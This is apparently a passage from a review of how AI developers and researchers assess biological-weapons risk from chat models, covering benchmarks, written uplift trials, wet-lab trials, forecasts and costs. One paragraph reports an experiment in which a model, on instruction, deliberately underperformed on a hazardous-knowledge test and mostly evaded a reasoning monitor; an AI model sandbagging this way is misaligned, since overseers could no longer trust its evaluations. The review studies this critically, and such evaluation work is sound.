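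Contamination can also make scores misleadingly high. If the questions or their answers appeared in a model's training data, the model may have memorized them without being able to solve a new problem. This is a greater risk for tests made from published protocols than for OpenAI's tacit-knowledge questions, which OpenAI has never published. Keeping questions secret doesn't prevent every kind of leak, however. In a separate OpenAI test of protein binding, some interim versions of the model used the name of a software setting to infer how many correct answers to expect. OpenAI is now retiring that test.

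*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written by the research organisation Epoch AI soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, makes the most detailed case against inferring danger from these scores. Epoch AI looked at what eight AI companies had published. Benchmarks made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological risk tests, half of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Models had already outscored the human experts on most of the public benchmarks. One of these, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge whose questions Epoch AI likens to a science quiz. Epoch AI also doubts that the errors planted in ProtocolQA are much like the mistakes people make, and points out that an attacker could look up the original protocols, which are public.

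Epoch AI thinks better of the VCT, which tests tacit knowledge relevant to making animal viruses. A model that outperforms virologists on this test is more plausibly useful to a terrorist than one that does well on a quiz. But a multiple-choice test cannot measure manual skill or account for whether a person has a laboratory. Epoch AI therefore remains sceptical about inferring uplift from such tests. It concluded that the evidence available in 2025 made the danger plausible but did not strongly support it.

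The same reading seems right for the later scores. A rise from 44 to 56 per cent on the VCT makes it more likely that a model's advice is sound, but does not show that the advice provides uplift. Zhang and colleagues start from this gap between sound advice and uplift in their study of novices. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes SecureBio's own aim as now moving beyond testing whether a model knows biology towards testing whether it "meaningfully expand[s] harmful biological capabilities".

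### Can a low score rule danger out?

Developers often use benchmarks to decide whether a model needs an expensive trial. A model that cannot answer written questions about why an experiment failed is unlikely to guide a beginner through the physical work, so a poor score may be enough to set the worry aside. Epoch AI accepts this reasoning and regards a low score as a good sign but a high one as ambiguous.

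OpenAI's card applies the argument to both novices and experts. Astra beat the experts' bar on most of the troubleshooting tests, so as a precaution OpenAI treats it as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. OpenAI also ran four tests of biological design and prediction, which relate to helping an expert make something new and highly dangerous. Astra scored below the threshold on all four, and OpenAI concluded that its strictest biological category did not apply.

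A score below a company's threshold is reassuring only if the threshold is low enough. AI Frontiers objects that companies' thresholds have become so high that a real virologist, who has enough skill to do serious harm, might fall below them. Under OpenAI's threshold for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a model that scored 25 per cent would beat the average expert and still not count as concerning. Yet a novice who could consult an average virologist at any hour would have a good deal of help.

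A low score is reassuring only if it reflects a lack of ability. Refusals, poor instructions and too little time can lower scores, which is why OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound. A model could also underperform deliberately, which is known as sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberately wrong answers. Astra was following instructions, so these results do not show that it hides its abilities by itself. But OpenAI admits that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging, so a low score alone is less reassuring.

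### What developers leave out of their reports

Readers can weigh these problems only if developers explain how they ran a test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out 28 things that a report on a chemical or biological benchmark should contain, which its authors chose after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. They fall into six groups:

- the threat that the test is meant to represent
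- how the designers built and marked it
- how the testers drew out the model's best performance
- the model's results, with their uncertainty
- the performance of human experts, or another comparison
- what the developer concludes, and what would change its mind

If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, which then publicly confirms having seen it. STREAM grades only how a test is reported, so a full account of a poor benchmark could still score highly.

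Reed and colleagues, who had all helped to write the standard, applied it to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Usually two of the three researchers assessed each test separately, then all three resolved any disagreements. The companies could comment on the results. Of 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and seven were met by none. None of the reports included an example question, a full account of how the testers had elicited the model's best performance, or concrete conditions under which the developer would abandon its conclusion.

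Google DeepMind gave the margin of uncertainty for its VCT result but not the human experts' score, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' score but not the uncertainty. Anthropic also reported a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons in so little detail that readers could not tell whether it tested recall, reasoning or planning. These reports came out before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed available. Epoch AI found that four other companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about testing for biological risk by mid-2025.

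The most important omission is a statement of which results would change a developer's conclusion, because a developer that hasn't set this in advance can always explain away an awkward score. Epoch AI also notes that companies have an incentive to test too little or understate what they find, since a worrying result brings extra safety work. OpenAI's 2026 card sets a numerical threshold for each of its current biology tests. For three of the four design and prediction tests, OpenAI says the threshold was difficult to choose and expects to revise both the methods and the thresholds.

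## Do non-specialists with a chat model do better on written tasks?

Written uplift trials measure how much a chat model helps a person, which benchmarks do not measure. People answer questions or draft a plan, some with a chat model and some with only the internet, and researchers compare the results. Two early trials, with models from 2023, found no clear benefit. Novices using models from 2025 did far better on most written tasks than novices without them, though often worse than the models did alone.

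### The first two studies

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at RAND in which twelve teams of three researchers played the part of attackers. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios, one with only the internet and two with a chat model as well. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Most teams were meant to include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models, so they were not novices.

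Four biologists and four security specialists scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The biologists judged the biology and the security specialists judged the operation. The researchers then combined the two scores:

viability = √(biological score × operational score)

This formula lowers the score of a plan that is strong on one side and weak on the other. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gives an ordinary average of 2.9 but a viability score of 2.4. The lower score makes sense because good logistics can't make an attack work if the biology doesn't.

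Teams with a model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. If models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64 per cent of the time. No plan reached the "satisfactory" band, which starts at 7.

Twelve teams are too few to detect a modest effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect, calculated from their scores, runs from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. The result still counts against a large effect, because a 0.8-point gain would raise the internet-only average only to 4.3, which on RAND's scale is a plan with multiple flaws.

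The models' refusals also limited what the exercise could show. One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its teams mostly went back to a search engine. The other answered more readily, but in small pieces, and its teams lost time checking the answers. Mouton and colleagues therefore measured the help people could get from 2023 models with their safeguards on, and those models may have contained much more information than they gave out.

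Results from three extra teams suggest that the people on a team mattered more than the model. Two of the teams had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, which made them the closest to novices. Even with a model, they had the lowest and third-lowest scores of all fifteen teams. No similar team worked without a model, so its effect on their scores is unknown. The third team knew language models well but had no background in biology, and it had the highest score, 5.24. Its chat records showed that the biology in its plan came mainly from careful reading of published research. Its score is also a little inflated, because only four judges marked the plan and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

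OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger trial, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group also had access to GPT-4. Participants worked alone on five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Specialists then marked the answers out of 10 without knowing which came from people with access to GPT-4.

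Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness, which meant including the practical details needed for each step, rose by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. People with the model didn't finish faster or rate the tasks as easier.

None of these gains was statistically significant, partly because OpenAI made many comparisons. A researcher who runs 20 tests at the usual 0.05 level should expect one false alarm even if there are no real effects. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would have to reach 0.0025. OpenAI used this correction and says the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only thing tested. With 25 people in each arm, only very large effects could meet the corrected threshold. Like Vaccaro and colleagues,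 OpenAI considered a missed danger worse than a false alarm, so it thought significance tests were poorly suited to an early warning.

The trial can't show that experts gain more from a model than students do, because the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent a fair amount of time on its refusals. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25. The gain in completeness is also doubtful, because a model writes down every detail it produces, while a person with a search engine may find a detail and not record it.

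Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, given such limitations, nobody should treat the findings of either study as conclusive. That was fair. The studies had not shown that chat models were harmless, but they also gave little reason to think that the models of 2023 were dangerous.

### Eight sets of tasks

Zhang and colleagues ran a much broader trial with models from 2025. They gave 57 novices biology tasks from eight sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench. Participants with models could use several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and could check one against another. Participants without models had to switch off even the AI summaries in their search engine.

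The 57 novices belonged to two separate groups. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology answered the written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. Each person's results with models could therefore be compared with their own results without them, which removes differences in talent from the comparison. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. They typically did one long coding or design task each, with or without models.

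The main result is an odds ratio of 4.16, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Zhang and colleagues describe this as being 4.16 times more accurate, but odds are not the same as accuracy. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The novices without models were right about 5 per cent of the time, which gives odds of 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, and converting back gives:

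0.219 ÷ (1 + 0.219) = 0.18, or 18 per cent

Zhang and colleagues put the adjusted figure at just over 17 per cent, so accuracy was about three and a half times as high as without help. By the same calculation, the confidence interval runs from about 12 to 27 per cent. The odds ratio and the increase in accuracy differ more when people start from a higher score. If the novices had been right half the time without help, the same odds ratio would have taken them to 81 per cent, only 1.6 times as accurate.

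The gain varied a great deal from one set to another:

| Task | Time limit | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours a question | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours a question | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Coding task with the largest gain | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology design task | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The first two tests give no partial credit, which can exaggerate small improvements. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted how many changes each answer needed to be correct. People with models also did better on this measure at every point the researchers checked.

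Each person had to submit a best guess every half hour. On most sets, the guesses of people with models kept improving, while those of people without models hardly changed. A test limited to a single exchange with a model would have missed some of this benefit. But the half-hourly checks may have made the people without models look weaker than real novices would be. People could stop once they felt they had made no real progress since the last check. Most of those answering written questions were paid by the hour with no bonus for correct answers, so they might have given up sooner than someone determined to find an answer.

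The long virology task is the only set where models didn't help. Everyone had two hours to study a published paper that described the main method, then up to 11 hours to complete six pieces of work. The people without models did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing out the paper removed the hardest part, which was finding it. If they are right, models help novices largely by finding and sorting through the literature, which is less useful to someone who already has the right document. But this was a single task with about 15 participants, and the researchers had accidentally left a required part out of the instructions. On one of the three coding tasks, nobody in either group scored.

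Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score. On the Virology Capabilities Test they got 27.7 per cent against the experts' 22.2, and on the human pathogen test 41.3 against 31.0. The experts stayed ahead in general molecular biology, by 32.5 to 25.3. The testing conditions favoured the novices, who had up to 90 minutes for each question while the experts had 15 to 30. The experts also worked without a chat model, which few specialists would do now. The scores show that a novice with a model and plenty of time can answer some questions that a virologist with less time gets wrong, but they don't show that the novice knows as much as a virologist.

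The trial's weakest point is that only ten people produced the written results. They answered hundreds of questions, but their answers are better evidence about those ten people than about novices in general. Some participants had tested language models before or had practice in writing prompts, and may have got more out of the models than a typical beginner would. Even so, the gains on the two multiple-choice tests in the table are so large that chance or careless marking is unlikely to explain them. A model also couldn't earn marks on these tests by writing at length, whereas it might have done so in OpenAI's trial.

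### Why models often did better alone

On most of the sets, the best model working alone scored higher than the novices who had models to help them, so many of the novices would have done better by copying the model's answers. In molecular biology, the model alone scored 49.2 per cent and the assisted novices scored 25.3 per cent. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5 and 42.2 per cent.

A person improves on a model's answers only if they fix more mistakes than they add. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and a novice who distrusts some of its answers changes a fifth of the right ones to wrong ones, which leaves 48. If the novice also corrects a tenth of the 40 wrong answers, the total rises to 52, still eight fewer than the model got alone. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners can't recognise a wrong answer, which would explain why they both change right answers and leave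 wrong ones uncorrected.

Improving on a model's answers gets harder as models improve. If a model is right half the time, someone who fixes half its errors does better than the model alone as long as they spoil less than half of its correct answers. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, the same person must spoil fewer than one correct answer in 18. Better models could therefore widen the gap between models alone and people using them, even if people use them no worse than before.

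Part of the gap comes from comparing the novices with the best model on each set, which was known only afterwards. The novices had to choose between models without knowing which was strongest. They sent only a third of their messages to Gemini 2.5 Pro, their most popular choice. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the trial, and just 11 per cent of participants used it.

The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. The novices with models scored 27.8 per cent on the questions they attempted, while the best model alone scored 21.1 and the average model 10.7. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model helps on more open questions. They may be right, but a few participants found some of the exam's questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that set early because of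 it. The novices also had up to four hours per question and could search the web. Someone who found the answer on a web page would not have needed a model, and a few such cases could account for much of the seven-point lead.

Someone who learned to use the models better could gain more than these novices did, so the trial may understate how much the models could help a skilled user. But the models' own scores may overstate how much they would help a novice with a project, because those scores come from ready-made questions and the novice would have to work out what to ask.

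### What 89.6 per cent says about safeguards

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 per cent of participants with models had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. They conclude that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use in realistic situations. The figure is weaker evidence than this suggests, because it counts everyone who didn't mention trouble with safety filters. After each task, participants wrote a paragraph or more about how it had gone, and a language model found signs of such trouble in the notes of 10.4 per cent of participants.

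The suggested topics for the notes included moments when a model was unhelpful or frustrating, but not refusals specifically. A participant who got a single refusal and then reworded an innocent question might never have written it down.

The participants were also answering test questions about laboratory work, and a safeguard that allows such questions may still block an explicit request for help with a weapon. Most participants did not face the strictest safeguards of the time. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that, of its own models, only the Claude Opus 4 family had classifiers that block dangerous biology in real time, and few participants used Opus 4. Safeguards evidently did respond to some of the material, because when the researchers gave the long virology task to four models without a human, two refused most or all of it.

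The finding does show that refusals in mid-2025 weren't enough to cancel the models' benefit. People had several models to choose from, and their scores on sensitive virology questions still rose about fivefold. This is a real weakness in the safeguards, but the questions tested practical knowledge with many legitimate uses, and we can't tell from the trial how the same models would have responded to someone planning an attack.

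### Developers' own planning trials

Like RAND, developers have asked people to write a plan, which is a task closer to the real threat. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts marked the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved. People with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors, which are errors serious enough to make a plan fail.

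Anthropic presents this as an update to RAND's result and attributes the change to better models. That is probably most of the explanation, but RAND's teams also had to work with models that refused requests, while Anthropic's participants didn't. The earlier models may have been able to provide some of the same help if they had answered. Separating the two causes would require giving an old model and a new one, both without safeguards, to similar groups of people.

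The groups in such trials are small. In discussing Anthropic's work, Zhang and colleagues complain that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. With so few people, one gifted or lazy participant can noticeably shift a group's average. Anthropic also designed the trials of its own product, although it has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that requires it to add safeguards.

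More recently, Anthropic has tested people with PhDs in biology. In a 2025 written virology task, those with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers trials with 33 such biologists. Those with a model earned an average of 64% of the available marks for a catastrophic scenario, compared with 37% for those without. Even the best plans were not fully viable.

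These trials concern a different danger from the one that novices pose. Biologists start with knowledge that novices lack, so they can gain more points from a model even when their scores rise by a smaller factor. In the Mythos Preview card, biologists' scores rose by 27 percentage points, a factor of 1.7. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices' accuracy rose by about 12 points, a factor of three and a half. A larger ratio among novices therefore doesn't mean that they are the greater worry, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

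### Accuracy, completeness and viable plans

The studies also measure success differently. Zhang and colleagues mostly counted correct answers, which is the most objective measure but the furthest from an attack. Someone could answer every question correctly without knowing how to put the answers in order. OpenAI scored accuracy and completeness separately for each stage, and set each stage in a different context so that nobody's answers could add up to a usable plan. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the trial couldn't test whether people could make the stages fit together.

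A plan tests exactly that, but no one can try it out, so its score is a panel's opinion of whether it would work. In the RAND exercise, discussing the plans lowered the scores by half a point, more than twice the difference between teams with and without models.

An average score can also hide whether a plan contains a fatal error, and one is enough to make it fail. Suppose that plans written with the internet alone contain six fatal errors on average, plans written with a model contain three, and the errors occur at random. The chance that a plan has none is then e^(−6), or 0.25 per cent, without the model and e^(−3), or 5 per cent, with it. Halving the average number of errors therefore makes a sound plan 20 times as likely. But if ten people each wrote a plan with the model, there would be a 60 per cent chance that none of the plans was sound.

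The numbers are invented, and real errors probably cluster around the same few difficult steps, which would make the improvement smaller. But they show how a model can help a great deal in a trial where no plan was viable. A count of fatal errors, which Anthropic reports alongside its scores, is therefore more informative than an average mark or the number of perfect plans. The count is accurate only if experts notice every error on paper, and some errors would show up only in a laboratory.

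## Do non-specialists with a chat model do better in a laboratory?

Few studies have tested whether novices can carry out a sound plan in a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues describe the earlier ones as either very short or limited to ten people at most. In their own trial, the largest so far, people with chat models were no more likely to complete all the core tasks than people with only the internet, although they tended to get a little further. A later study of their notebooks suggests that bad advice held many of them back.

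### The Los Alamos pilot

In December 2025, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, reported a small pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab attempted a common, harmless procedure that takes about three days. Five, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, while the other five had only the internet. Everyone worked alone under observation, with the necessary supplies and two attempts.

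On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without. A final laboratory test checked whether the procedure had produced what it was supposed to. One person in each group failed this test, leaving three successes with the model and two without.

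Chance could easily explain these differences. If four out of ten people would succeed on their first attempt whatever help they got, a random split would put at least three of those four in the model group 26 per cent of the time. The researchers claim only that their results are consistent with uplift.

Uplift would have been hard to detect in the pilot even with more participants, because the task was too easy. Most of the internet group eventually completed it, so the model could add little. An expert also stepped in whenever someone got stuck, for instance to help word another prompt, and a novice working alone would not have that help. The researchers recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without a model.

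In the preparatory runs, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could process images and audio. It repeatedly gave confident instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none, which left the volunteers badly confused. Someone who knew the equipment would presumably have ignored the instructions. The problem seemed to disappear when the researchers switched to o1, so it does not explain failures in the pilot itself. However, participants complained that o1's answers were too detailed and that reading them slowed the work down.

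The researchers suggest that developers could exploit this weakness by having models refuse to explain how to operate common laboratory equipment. That might slow down an attacker, but it would also frustrate students who need the same instructions.

### The Active Site trial

The trial reported by Hong and colleagues ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and gave its 153 participants 39 four-hour sessions. Participants were laboratory beginners with at most two weeks of relevant experience, but most were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects. The 127 people who took a reasoning test at the end averaged about 115, a higher score than roughly five in six people in the general population would get.

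The organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory and told participants what to achieve, but not how. Participants had to find a protocol, work out how to use the equipment and choose supplies from a list that included things they didn't need. They could try each task as often as they liked. The organisers randomly chose 77 participants who could use models without safety classifiers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. They blocked all chat models for the other 76. Four of those 76 later admitted to occasionally using AI tools to study, but leaving them out did not change any of the conclusions.

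The tasks were harmless stand-ins for steps in making a virus. The first was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were keeping cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The fifth was measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The researchers kept the tasks biologically separate, so the results did not form a working project. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

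The trial's main measure, registered before it began, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so, compared with five of the 76 without. The risk ratio (the success rate with models divided by the rate without) was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
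| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

People with models did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval in the table includes 1, the value for no effect.

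The clearest sign of a benefit came from cell culture, where people with models succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant among all participants (*P* = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 62.5 per cent of those without, which was a significant difference (*P* = 0.025).

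The evidence is weaker than these *P* values suggest. The researchers used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit, and a test that also allowed for harm would roughly double the values. They also tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests, which gives a 19 per cent chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. A model could plausibly help with cell culture, because participants got usable step-by-step instructions for it, but the result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

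The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it without one.

### Why so few completions leave the question open

Only nine people in the trial completed all three core tasks, four in the model group and five in the internet group, so the comparison depends on very few people. If two of the five in the internet group had been in the model group instead, the split would have been six to three. The risk ratio would then have been about 2, and people might have read the trial as a warning.

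The researchers had planned for much higher completion rates. Their pilot work suggested that about 19 per cent of people would finish without models and 40 per cent with them, and a trial with 75 people in each group would have had a 90 per cent chance of detecting that difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder, and only 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group finished. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an increase to 12 per cent with models (an odds ratio of 2). By the usual formula, a 90 per cent chance of detecting that increase would take roughly 450 people in each group, about six times as many as took part.

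The lack of a significant difference is therefore consistent with the model having no effect, or with it doubling a novice's chance of finishing. A very large effect fits the result less well. If 40 per cent of the model group had finished, as the researchers had planned for, about 31 people would have done so instead of four.

The trial also shows the drawback of the Los Alamos researchers' advice to choose a task that almost nobody can complete without a model. Such a task works well if models help a large share of people succeed, but a more modest improvement can go undetected. If five people succeed without a model, a 50 per cent increase adds only two or three more.

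### Partial progress and the pooled estimate

With so few finishers, Hong and colleagues looked for evidence in the work of people who didn't finish. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group reached each one. More people with models reached 21 of the 22. The exception was the final step of the DNA task. (Active Site's own summary gives the count as 16 out of 17.)

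The group with chat models did better on 21 of the 22 steps, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps are not independent. Everyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also reached the first four, so a group that gets a few more people through the first step can stay ahead on the later ones without any further help. A statistical model that accounted for this, by looking only at how far each person got, put the probability that chat models helped at between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

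The count also depends on which threshold the researchers used. For the virus task, ten people in each group reached the halfway mark that the researchers had registered in advance. The later analysis used a lower mark, and the model group was ahead by that measure.

The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model. It assumes that the effects on different tasks are related, so results from a task many people completed, such as cell culture, help to estimate the effect on tasks that few completed. It also allows for differences in skill between participants. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated risk ratio is 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true ratio lies in that range, and about a one in seven chance that it is 1 or less,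 which would mean that chat models make no difference or make success less likely.

This interval and the one for the main result both end at 2.62 by coincidence. The main result is for completing three tasks, while the pooled figure is for one typical task that nobody in the trial attempted. For all three core tasks together, the same statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

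Hong and colleagues chose this analysis post hoc, after seeing how few people had finished. There are many reasonable ways to combine five tasks, so researchers who choose one after seeing the data can unintentionally pick one that makes their results look stronger. To reduce this risk, Hong and colleagues compared four versions, chose the one that best predicted data held back from it, and found that all four gave similar pooled estimates. That makes 1.42 a sensible best guess and a good starting point for planning the next trial, but the result of this trial is still inconclusive.

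Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had models became less confident that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

All these estimates also apply only to the conditions of the trial. Someone working alone would have to find their own materials and laboratory and combine all the steps into one project, which would make the task harder. But they might have more than eight weeks, and they could use a model in the evenings, which the organisers did not allow. Both of these would make it easier.

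### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 77 people to forecast the results before anyone knew them. There were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare their median forecasts with the share of people who actually completed the core tasks:

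| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But they predicted the relative effect of the models better than the superforecasters did. The ratio between the virologists' two medians is 1.3, close to the trial's pooled estimate, while the superforecasters' medians imply that models would double the success rate. With only 17 virologists, neither comparison is very reliable.

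The institute also asked forecasters how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage. The median forecast was 0.3 per cent. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the results of the trial. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent.

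The small change seems reasonable, since the question covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks and the trial tested only one part of what an attacker would have to do. The forecasters also disagreed far too widely for the trial to settle their differences. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, which is at least 200 times as high. Their answers later moved closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts by then, so some may have been following the group.

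The forecasters were asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25 per cent of people with models succeeded and only 5 per cent of those without. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk in that case was 0.7 per cent, so a fivefold uplift would roughly double their estimate. They didn't expect such a result soon, and predicted that about 7 per cent of people with models would finish in a 2026 repeat and about 11 per cent in a 2030 one.

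### Cost and speed

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published the reflections of a member of the trial's team. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. That is comparable to the cost of a good benchmark. The post's estimates are $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. The team member considers money less of an obstacle than finding people who can run a laboratory study on this scale.

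The greater difficulty is that models change faster than a trial can test them. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. GPT-5 became available to participants on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. The results appeared six months after the last session, but a developer usually has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

METR's post therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to check individual models in between. The trials would show how far the benchmarks can be trusted. The plan works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release, when a trial finds more uplift than expected. A developer can't do that with an open-weight model, because other people already have copies.

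Two trials a year would be a great improvement, but trials of the same size would have the same weakness. The Active Site trial cost about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 450 people in each group would cost around $11 million, though the actual cost should be lower because many of the costs are fixed. Making the tasks easier or the trial longer might be a cheaper way to get more participants to finish.

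### What the notebooks showed

The original analysis of the DNA task suggested that manual skill was the problem. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied collection of DNA and a suitable method of joining them. They could do this at a computer, where a chat model should be most useful. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people completed the task, so 44 appeared to have chosen correctly and then failed in the laboratory.

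In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis based on participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, with the correct ones somewhere among them. That is rather like counting a student as right for ticking most of the boxes. The researchers instead looked at which pieces each person had used in their last attempt, and whether the method could have worked:

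| Stage of the DNA task | People with models |
|---|---|
| In the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a method that could have worked | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

On this count, 31 of the 60 followed a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 17 failed and 12 succeeded. The success rate in the hands-on part is therefore 41 per cent (12 out of 29), not 21 per cent (12 out of 56).

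This suggests that bad advice was a bigger part of the problem and poor manual skill a smaller one. The conversations support that reading, because the models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use. But some of the unworkable plans in the notebooks may have come from participants who left out something important, misread a correct answer or never asked. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from mid-2025 did much worse with poorly written prompts than models from 2026 did, so in many cases both the model and the user may have contributed.

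41 per cent is probably too high an estimate of what the other participants would have achieved with a better plan. The 29 people with a workable plan were not a random sample. They may have been more careful, asked better questions or noticed mistakes sooner, and any of these could also have helped them in the laboratory. There is some evidence for this from cell culture, where people who scored higher on the reasoning test were more likely to succeed.

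Counting only the last attempt may also push the figure up. Suppose someone starts with a workable plan, makes a mistake carrying it out, wrongly blames the plan and changes it. The reanalysis counts that person as having the wrong plan, although poor technique caused the first failure. People who succeeded can't be miscounted this way, because they must have had a workable plan. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore say only that the hands-on success rate "could be as high as 41%".

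If the 31 people with unworkable plans had been given good ones and had then succeeded 41 per cent of the time, there would have been about 13 more successes, making the total 25 of 77, or 32 per cent, compared with 18 per cent in the internet group. If they had been only half as likely to succeed, the total would have been about 24 per cent. The first result would look like substantial uplift, but in a trial of this size the difference in the second could easily be chance.

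The reanalysed figures cover only people with models. Of the 76 people without models, 14 also completed the DNA task, so at least 14 found a workable plan through ordinary searching. The models' mistakes can explain why so many of their users failed, but the figures don't show whether those users would have planned better or worse without a model.

### Would newer models have helped more?

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they think future trials could find greater uplift. That seems likely, at least for the DNA task. The improvement in models also casts doubt on the forecast that only 7 per cent of people with models would finish in a 2026 repeat of the trial, hardly more than in the 2025 internet group.

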